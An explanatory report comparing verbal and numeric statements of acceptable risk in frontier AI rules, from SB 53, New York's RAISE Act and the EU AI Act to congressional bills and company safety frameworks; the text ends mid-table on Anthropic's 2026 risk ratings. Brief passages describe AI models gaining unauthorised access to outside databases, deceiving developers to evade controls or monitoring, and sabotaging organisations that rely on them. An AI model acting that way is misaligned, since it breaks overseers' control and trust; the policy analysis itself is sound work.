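# Should AI risk regulation state acceptable risk in words or in numbers?

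## What does it mean to state acceptable risk in words or in numbers?

Governments and companies that write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how much risk to accept. The decision is most urgent for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because people could misuse these models to build biological weapons or attack computer networks, and developers might lose control of them. Developers cannot release models without some chance of such harm, so every rule short of a ban leaves some risk.

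A rule can limit risk with a verbal standard, such as the common phrase "unreasonable risk", which attaches no probability to its words. Or it can use a numeric threshold, a probability or frequency of a defined harm, such as one chance in a million per year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models become intolerable. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), the promise allowed companies to define their thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by safeguards or by the setting in which people use the model, so long as someone could check whether a model had crossed them.

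### Risk, and the stand-ins for it

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. ISO 31000, the general international standard on managing risk in organisations, defines risk more broadly as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including welcome effects (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Safety engineers define risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, and most writing on frontier AI follows them.

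Probability and severity can be combined in more than one way. The simplest is to multiply them. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people comes to 0.1 expected deaths a year, the same as a 1 in 10 yearly chance of a single death. Many people would still consider the thousand-death accident worse, and a regulator who agrees needs a separate limit for each size of accident. Engineers draw these limits as a line on an F–N diagram, which plots the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people against N.

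Many AI rules do not limit risk directly at all. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold by what they measure and what job they do:

- A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations to pick out general-purpose models with "systemic risk".
- A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. Being able to talk a novice through making a dangerous virus would be an example.
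- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself.

Compute and capability are stand-ins for risk, because whether a model causes a disaster also depends on what happens after it is trained. More computing power tends to make a more able model. For that ability to kill anyone, a person with bad intentions has to get access to the model, get past its safeguards, find materials and money, and avoid being noticed by the police, or the model has to act against its operators' wishes and they have to fail to stop it. A compute threshold measures only the computing power used in training. A capability threshold is closer to the risk because it measures what the model can do, but it still leaves out the safeguards, the attackers and the defenders. Two copies of one model have the same compute and the same underlying abilities, yet they pose different risks if one is behind strict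 access controls and anybody can download the other.

Regulators use compute anyway because they can estimate it before the model exists and because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, whoever runs or monitors the computing facilities may be able to verify it. The same report cautions that better algorithms keep making old cut-offs obsolete and that compute does not measure how a model spreads through the economy. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would therefore use it only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that compute set "a floor, not a ceiling", so that a large training run can put a model under stricter rules but a small one cannot exempt it from them.

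Capability thresholds can more reasonably be called limits on risk than compute thresholds can. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung count capability thresholds, but not compute thresholds, among the criteria for accepting risk, and propose using risk thresholds to help set them. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds mostly capture whether a harm is possible and often leave out external factors, such as who the attackers are.

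A law can therefore contain exact numbers without stating acceptable risk in numbers. The figure 10<sup>25</sup>, for example, specifies neither a harm nor a probability. A capability threshold can also leave the accepted risk unstated. Whoever allows the sale of models just below a given level of ability has accepted the risk of a model at that level, perhaps without estimating it. Raman and colleagues describe this as implicitly encoding a tolerance for risk.

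### Three places for a word or a number

A rule that does limit risk has to deal with the harm, the probability of the harm, and the standard of proof, which is how sure a decision-maker must be before acting on a claim (here, the claim that a model stays within the limit). Its author can use words or numbers in each place. Take two invented rules:

A numeric rule could allow a model at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing more than 1,000 deaths, and require the developer to show with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit. A verbal rule could prohibit a model from posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and require the developer to show by clear and convincing evidence that the model complies.

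| What the rule has to settle | Numeric rule | Verbal rule |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | more than 1,000 deaths | "catastrophe" |
| Its probability | at most 1 in 10,000 per year | "unreasonable risk" |
| The standard of proof | 95% confidence | "clear and convincing evidence" |

The 1 in 10,000 and the 95% are easy to confuse because both are probabilities. The 1 in 10,000 is a limit on how often the catastrophe would happen, while the 95% is how confident the developer must be, given its evidence, that the risk is below that limit. Suppose one developer's best estimate of the yearly chance is 1 in 50,000, but it fails the rule because its evidence is too thin to exclude, with 95% confidence, a chance as high as 1 in 2,000. A rival passes with a best estimate of 1 in 20,000 because its evidence is good enough to exclude anything above 1 in 12,000 with the same confidence. The rival's model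 meets the rule despite its higher estimated risk because its developer knows more about it.

The two figures also interact, so a developer can satisfy the numeric rule even when the overall chance of catastrophe exceeds the limit. For example, a developer might be 95% sure that its model has a one in a million yearly chance of causing the catastrophe, but see a 5% chance that it has badly misunderstood the model and the true figure is 1 in 100. Averaged over what the developer believes, the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 5% of 1 in 100, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit. Almost all of that risk comes from the 5% of doubt that the standard of proof allows the developer to set aside. Requiring 99% confidence or applying the limit to the average would catch this case.

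The parts of the verbal rule are harder to separate. "Unreasonable" takes the place of a probability, but a judge who applies it may also consider the model's benefits, what further precautions would have cost and what other developers do. A 1 in 10,000 risk could then be reasonable for a model that speeds up cancer research and unreasonable for one that writes advertisements. Replacing the word with a figure either removes that weighing or leaves it to whoever picks the figure. "Catastrophe" is also open to interpretation. It might include a month-long power cut that kills 900 people, which the numeric rule would not cover.

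The numeric rule also depends on words, because somebody has to interpret "causing". For example, if a terrorist used a model but could have managed with a search engine, it is unclear whether the model caused the deaths. The rule could cover residual risk, which is all the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, or marginal risk, which is only what the model adds to the risk that would exist without it. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers who take the marginal approach use quite different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. They also warn that total risk can rise gradually while each step looks small. In addition, the numeric rule applies to each model separately. If ten models each sit exactly at the limit, and their dangers are independent, the yearly chance that at least one of them causes the catastrophe is about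 1 in 1,000.

A rule's author can choose words or numbers separately in each of the three places, so there are eight possible combinations. A nuclear case shows how a verbal standard of proof applies to an engineering question. In 2007 a licensing board of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide whether the owner of the Oyster Creek plant was checking the reactor's corroding steel shell often enough. The board's decision, NRC (2007), found "reasonable assurance" that the shell would keep its necessary safety margin. Measurements of the steel are evidence about the margin, while "reasonable assurance" describes how firmly the board had to believe that the margin would hold. The board attached no percentage to the phrase in that finding.

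Much of the argument about words and numbers is confused because the two sides are talking about different parts of a rule, such as the limit on risk and the standard of proof. Juries convict people of murder without using a percentage, but that is a point about the standard of proof, so it doesn't answer someone who wants a one in a million limit on the probability of a pandemic. A regulator could adopt that limit and still let officials judge, in ordinary language, whether a developer had given enough proof of meeting it.

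### Bands, matrices and other forms in between

Several compromises lie between a bare word and a single figure. One is a band, which is a range of values. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines levels of likelihood that each span a factor of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so an assessor only has to get the order of magnitude right. Bands become risk tiers when each has a required response. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a scheme in which the responses range from filters on a model's output to a halt in development.

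A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives a typical version for general-purpose AI, with both scales running from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1%, and a likelihood of 5 means a chance above 90%. A severity of 1 is a mild inconvenience to the user, and a severity of 5 is a death or more than $10 million in damage. The assessor multiplies the two scores and focuses on the risks with the highest results.

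This version works badly for catastrophes. A 1 in 200 chance and a one in a billion chance both score 1 for likelihood, and one death scores the same for severity as a million deaths. Models that meet the invented numeric rule and models that break it by a factor of fifty therefore fall in the same corner of the grid. That corner scores 5 (1 times 5), the same as a near-certain mild inconvenience (5 times 1). The scores are also only ordered labels, so level 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as level 2. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, counts 24 faults in such grids, including this compression of wide ranges into single levels, and would replace them with fully quantitative methods.

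Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, still strongly recommend risk matrices because they are easy to use and let a company compare different kinds of risk. They concede that the ratings depend on how finely the assessor describes each risk. A company that splits "bioterrorism" into twenty scenarios will get twenty entries, each less likely than the whole. Tenfold bands at the rare end of the scale would stop rare risks of very different likelihood from getting the same rating, but the ratings would still depend on how the company divides its risks into scenarios.

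Another compromise describes the harm in words and gives it a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, scores this form separately from limits that state both severity and probability in numbers. Caputo and colleagues prefer numbers where the evidence supports them, as they think it may for cyberattacks, and scenarios described in words where the estimates are too uncertain. Some rules set outer limits in numbers and use words for the range between them. British nuclear regulation, according to figures cited by Ziosi and colleagues, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, British practice requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost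 of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

### What each side hopes to gain

The choice between words and numbers affects who decides how much danger the public will bear, and when. People who favour numbers want that decision stated publicly before a model is released, in a form that lets outsiders compare developers and add up their risks. They can point to American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. People who favour words doubt that anyone can estimate such figures for a technology that keeps changing and has little history of accidents. They also want room to weigh benefits and to consider harms that nobody knows how to quantify, such as damage to fundamental rights.

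The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports both views from a meeting of officials, companies and researchers at the AI Action Summit in Paris. It records a warning that a probability can hide the value judgements behind it, and a reply that nuclear power was also a young industry when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Experts as a group seem lukewarm about numerical thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. Their average agreement that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers was 0.62 on a scale from −2 to 2, and 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement.

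## What do AI laws and bills say about how much risk is acceptable?

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, the European Union has its AI Act, and members of Congress have put forward three substantial bills. None of the enacted laws sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The California and New York laws do set a figure for how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe, which can be mistaken for a numerical limit on risk.

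### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

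The act puts a number on the harm but describes its probability only as "foreseeable" and "material", and defines neither word. A harm is foreseeable if someone could have anticipated it. In ordinary legal use, a risk is material if it is significant enough to matter to a decision. A 1 in 10 chance of a pandemic would easily meet both tests. A 1 in 10,000 chance arguably would too, since a careful company would want to know about it before releasing a model. It is unclear whether a 1 in 10 million chance would.

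California's SB 53 does not prohibit catastrophic risk. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to tell whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", but the developer chooses those thresholds. If a company's framework tolerated a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the company reported this honestly and kept to it, these duties would give California no obvious ground to stop the release, although other laws might.

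The act gives little detail on the standard of proof. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that called a risk low and turned out to be wrong would therefore have to show that it had reasonable grounds, but the act does not specify how confident it needed to be.

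SB 53 is more definite about marginal risk. It excludes harm from information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to argue that its model adds little danger. This helps limit the gradual rise in total risk that Ziosi and colleagues warn about.

New York came closer to setting a limit. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the prohibition, dropped a yearly independent audit and replaced "critical harm" with California's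 "catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The same amendment lowered the casualty figure from 100 to just over 50 and changed how the law uses it. The figure used to help define what a developer could not do but now mostly defines what a developer has to write about, so the lower number doesn't necessarily make the law stricter.

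An earlier version of RAISE also required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *California's SB 53*, but the amended text dropped that phrase. Read literally, it is much harder to show than foreseeability, because a 1 in 1,000 event can be foreseeable without being probable. The amended text does set a standard of proof for reporting incidents. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. That standard doesn't cover how sure a developer must be beforehand that no incident will occur.

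### What a year of SB 53 has settled

California has not yet settled much of how it will apply the terms of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and colleagues, came out about a year after the law passed and still treats some basic matters as choices for the state, including how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. Singer and colleagues defend the law's general approach, which trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it while the government checks their claims. They see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy.

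That evidence may not reveal much about what "material" means in practice. California's Office of Emergency Services must report on safety incidents every year from 1 January 2027, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. The summaries that companies send it about risks from their internal use of models are exempt from the state's public records law. The Department of Technology must also recommend, by 1 January 2027, whether to update the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

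Singer and colleagues report that AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The second and third are death or bodily injury caused by a loss of control of the model, or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The fourth requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that broke into a database without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer would seem to fit none of these descriptions.

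### "Acceptable" risk in Europe

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs and education or assist the police. Developers must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The article sets no level at which a risk becomes acceptable, and European law has no figure comparable to the 50 casualties.

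The dispute over this wording began before the act passed. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, criticised the European Commission's first draft, which told developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase came from European rules on medical devices, which explain that manufacturers need not reduce a risk further if doing so would worsen the balance of benefits and risks. The draft AI Act left out that explanation. Without it, developers have no obvious place to stop, because they can always add another test or safeguard.

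Medical devices offered a precedent. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international device standard that treated "as far as possible" like ALARP, the British test that lets a company consider cost. The clarification that followed excluded economic considerations. The device certifiers' industry group then complained that it was unclear where to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Certifiers now accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer has done enough, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino find that term vague to the point of being circular.

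They argue that strict wording did not stop manufacturers from weighing costs and gave them a reason to hide it. The evidence is suggestive at best. Industry complaints and consultants' advice show confusion and some concealment, but not that the devices became less safe.

The authors preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which required residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They drew on negligence law and wanted developers to openly weigh the seriousness of a risk against the burden of reducing it. They also wanted regulators and affected people to have a say, since how much risk to fundamental rights a society should bear is a question of values. One could object that "reasonably" is also vague, and that it invites a company to trade other people's rights against its own costs. But if companies make that trade anyway, as the history of medical devices suggests,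 requiring them to defend it in public has some advantage over ignoring it.

The final text, adopted in 2024, kept "judged to be acceptable" but left out "reasonably". It replaced "as far as possible" with Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". It also adopted a provision from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, limiting Article 9 to risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. It dropped Parliament's proposal to weigh safety measures against a system's benefits and moved Parliament's wording about consulting experts and outside stakeholders to a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty.

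This leaves two plausible readings. On the stricter one, "technically feasible" excludes cost, so a developer must adopt any design safeguard that engineers can build. On the looser one, the developer may consider cost, because the act also uses the word "reasonably" and refers nearby to an "appropriate balance". The looser reading fits better with the act's stated aim of proportionate regulation, but it is awkward because the words it relies on limit which risks and measures Article 9 covers, not what counts as "acceptable".

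Article 9 requires numbers only for testing. Developers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. For example, the maker of a tool that screens job applicants might decide in advance that the tool may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified candidates. But the developer chooses that figure, and it sets a standard for performance in a test without establishing how much harm to applicants is acceptable.

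Frontier models come under a different part of the act, which requires developers to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The act defines these in words, as risks with a significant impact on the European market or with negative effects on areas such as public health and security that can spread at scale. The details are in a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be based on a model's capabilities, though a company may add risk estimates. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached. A company can use other criteria for risks that tiers do not suit, except for a short list of risks that includes weapons and loss of control.

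The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and may go ahead only if it decides the risk is acceptable. This is stronger than SB 53, which contains no such promise to stop. But the company still decides what "acceptable" means, and the code lets it express its risk estimates as anything from a word such as "moderate" to a full probability distribution. The code does not bind companies or courts, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes, although the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to it.

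California, New York and the European code rely on companies to write down their own limits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such published frameworks.

### The bills in Congress

The federal proposals would give the government more power to refuse. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them as they stood in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The main differences concern who decides that a model is safe enough:

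- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to evaluate models.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent evaluators, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators test models inside the companies. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

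The SAFE AI Act would therefore leave much of the choice between words and numbers to officials, who could write a one in a million limit into the standards, or another adjective. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Such bounds would suit numbers, but they would limit stand-ins for risk, as a compute threshold does. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

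FRONTIER grew out of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which changed California's definitions. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft dropped the requirement that the harm arise from a single incident. Sixty poisonings in different cities, each killing one person with a model's help, would not meet California's definition but could count together under the draft. The draft also did not require actual harm for an event to be a critical safety incident, so a harmless database break-in could have qualified. The version of FRONTIER introduced in July 2026 let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank.

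### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been circulating in Congress. Its definition of catastrophic risk repeats California's almost word for word, including the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the company took the language "directly from existing standards in California law".

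Anthropic's draft takes wording from SB 53 but uses it for a different purpose. In SB 53, the wording helps define what a company must assess and disclose. In Anthropic's draft, it sets the conditions under which the government may block a model, so the government has to prove every qualification in the definition. A model with a 90% chance of killing 40 people and harming nobody else would fall below the casualty threshold, while a model with a 1% chance of killing 100 people could meet the definition, even though the expected toll is 36 deaths for the first model and one for the second.

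The draft adds that the risk must be "imminent" and, according to Novara Media, that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. Because imminence is about timing, this requirement can exclude risks that are quite probable. For example, a model with a steady 5% yearly chance of causing a disaster might never pose an imminent risk. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had used a looser phrase, proposing that officials have the power to stop or discourage the release of any model with "a significant risk of catastrophic harm".

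A judge would have to apply these words. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not issuing one.

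The case for such a high bar is that a government with a vague power to stop models could use it against companies it dislikes. Anthropic warned in its June proposals against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power", and Hashim himself describes the company as the target of a capricious executive. A casualty figure and an independent judge limit that kind of abuse, but they also cause delay and impose a heavy burden of proof at a time when evidence about a new model may be thin. After the criticism, Cimino said it may be time to "re-evaluate thresholds", and that Anthropic would revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

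### A number for the harm and an adjective for its probability

The table sets these texts side by side. For the three bills in Congress, it shows who would decide.

| Text | Harm | Probability | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Number: more than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Words: "foreseeable and material" | Words: good faith and reasonableness, for statements about risk |
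| RAISE Act, as signed in 2025 | Number: 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Words: "unreasonable" | None attached to the prohibition |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Number: same as SB 53 | Words: same as SB 53 | Words: same as SB 53, plus "reasonable belief" for reporting incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Words: harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Words: "acceptable" | Words: "judged", with no level of confidence |
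| EU code of practice | Words: "systemic risk" | Company's choice of words or numbers | Words: a safety margin for uncertainty |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | No binding federal safety standards | Government decides whether to block |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator decides on approval | Regulator decides on approval | Regulator decides on approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government safety standards | Government safety standards | Commerce Secretary decides whether to block |
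| Anthropic's draft | Number: same as SB 53 | Words: "foreseeable and material", and "imminent" | Words: court decides "without deference" |

American texts that define a catastrophe usually give a number for the harm and an adjective for its probability. The table makes this pattern look more widespread than it is, because New York's amendment and Anthropic's draft both copied California. Only the original RAISE Act had its own casualty figure and adjective, and New York has since replaced both. Europe uses words for both the harm and its probability.

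Legislators have a reason to put a number on the harm but not on its probability. After a disaster, officials can count the deaths and add up the damage, but they cannot observe how likely the disaster was. The harm figure therefore works well for deciding whether an event was a catastrophe. It is much less useful for deciding beforehand what risk is acceptable, because it is only a minimum. Killing 51 people and killing 50 million both exceed it, and a company or judge who thinks the second should be far less likely than the first has only the word "material" as a guide.

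## How do AI companies state the risk they accept?

When AI companies set their own limits, most describe what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards, then use words such as "acceptable", "severe" or "low" for the remaining risk. The organisation SaferAI reviewed twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found none that combined the severity of a harm with the probability the company would accept.

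### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains four capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The third covers AI systems that an organisation relies on so heavily that they could plausibly commit sabotage and make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research.

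Only the fourth threshold involves much arithmetic. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the change. Doubling means making two years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a field that normally improves ninefold each year would improve 81-fold. These figures measure the speed of research, not how likely faster research is to hurt anyone.

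Once a model crosses one of the weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that its developer make "a strong argument" that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm with it. Anthropic states the standard of proof, the probability and the harm in words rather than numbers. "Significantly" is the hardest to interpret because it could describe a proportional or an absolute increase. A rise from one in a billion to three in a billion triples the probability but adds almost nothing to the danger, while a rise from 10% to 12% is proportionally small but adds a great deal. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as threats to human existence, and addresses California's figure of 50 casualties in separate documents.

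OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also described the harm in more detail than its probability in the versions of their policies that SaferAI reviewed, which predate February 2026. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but SaferAI could not tell how probable such a harm could be before OpenAI would find the risk unacceptable. OpenAI did promise to "halt further development" of a model that reached its "Critical" level without adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

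Google DeepMind set its thresholds at a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". It gave no criteria for accepting risk from misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers would reject, because it considered its misalignment thresholds exploratory. Like the American laws, xAI's framework put a number on the harm but described everything else in words. Its figure for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and it had no equivalent for loss of control. The company wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable".

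Companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta decides not to release the model or stops developing it, while Anthropic and OpenAI apply stricter safeguards at each higher threshold. Ziosi and colleagues also find that companies often leave out a safety margin for errors in testing and rarely explain how they would combine several risks. A model could fall just short of the thresholds for weapons, hacking and sabotage, and most frameworks would give no guidance on whether the combination was acceptable.

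### Why a test score is not a probability of harm

A company can make a capability threshold more exact by tying it to a test score. According to SaferAI, xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

A pass mark on a test limits a model's score rather than the risk of an attack, because the same score is compatible with a high probability of an attack or a negligible one. Suppose a company releases a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous questions in a test, and the model answers 1 in 25, or 4% of the test questions. If each new attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, a person who makes 50 attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. But the answer may be useless to anyone without a laboratory,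 and perhaps nobody with a laboratory is asking such questions.

Scores also depend on how the testers work. Ziosi and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the results, and that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its users will have. Converting a score into a probability of harm also requires a quantitative risk model, which estimates the attackers and defences that a capability threshold leaves out.

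### How SaferAI scored the companies' limits

SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

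Scores for setting a risk tolerance, SaferAI's term for a risk threshold, were lower still. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and most of the others got less than 10%. The companies did somewhat better at describing a limit in words, but only Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored 50% or more, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. Meta scored highest, at 75%, because it listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. No company scored above 10% on combining severity with probability, and Meta got its 10% for hoping to encourage research on measuring risks and benefits. Almost every company scored zero on seeking outside guidance about how much risk to accept.

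SaferAI checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good, so a company could set its thresholds dangerously high and still score well. It also graded only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a careful company that publishes little would lose marks, while xAI lost none for releasing Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but the AI Lab Watch project, which considers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

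SaferAI awards marks for stating a probability, so low scores cannot show that companies ought to state one. The scores are better evidence that a reader of these frameworks could learn something about what the companies feared, but not how high a probability of it they would accept.

### From an acceptable level to a comparison with competitors

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version that SaferAI graded, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the original policy also committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

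Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues, again in the July version, that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models.

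The argument is reasonable for a single company, but every company can use it. Anthropic's old policy already contained a smaller version of it. As SaferAI points out, the policy allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection, because the increase in risk "attributable to us would be small".

Whether a model's marginal risk is small depends on the baseline it is measured against. Suppose an amateur has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a weapon with the help of a search engine, 4 in 1,000 with a company's previous model, 5 in 1,000 with a competitor's model and 6 in 1,000 with the company's new model. The new model's marginal risk is 5 in 1,000 measured against the search engine, 2 in 1,000 against the previous model and 1 in 1,000 against the competitor's. The company could honestly report any of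 the three. Ziosi and colleagues compare marginal risk with a principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. That principle gives everyone the same kind of baseline, but AI developers have no common one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses both marginal risk and what the company calls "absolute" risk. It defines marginal risk as the risk Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and "absolute" risk as the level the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. The second measure is useful because a company can't make it look smaller by pointing to a reckless competitor. But it assumes that other developers resemble Anthropic. If their safeguards are weaker, the real total could be high even when Anthropic's "absolute" rating is low.

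### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

The February report rated four threats:

| Threat | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation that relies on it | "Very low but not negligible" |
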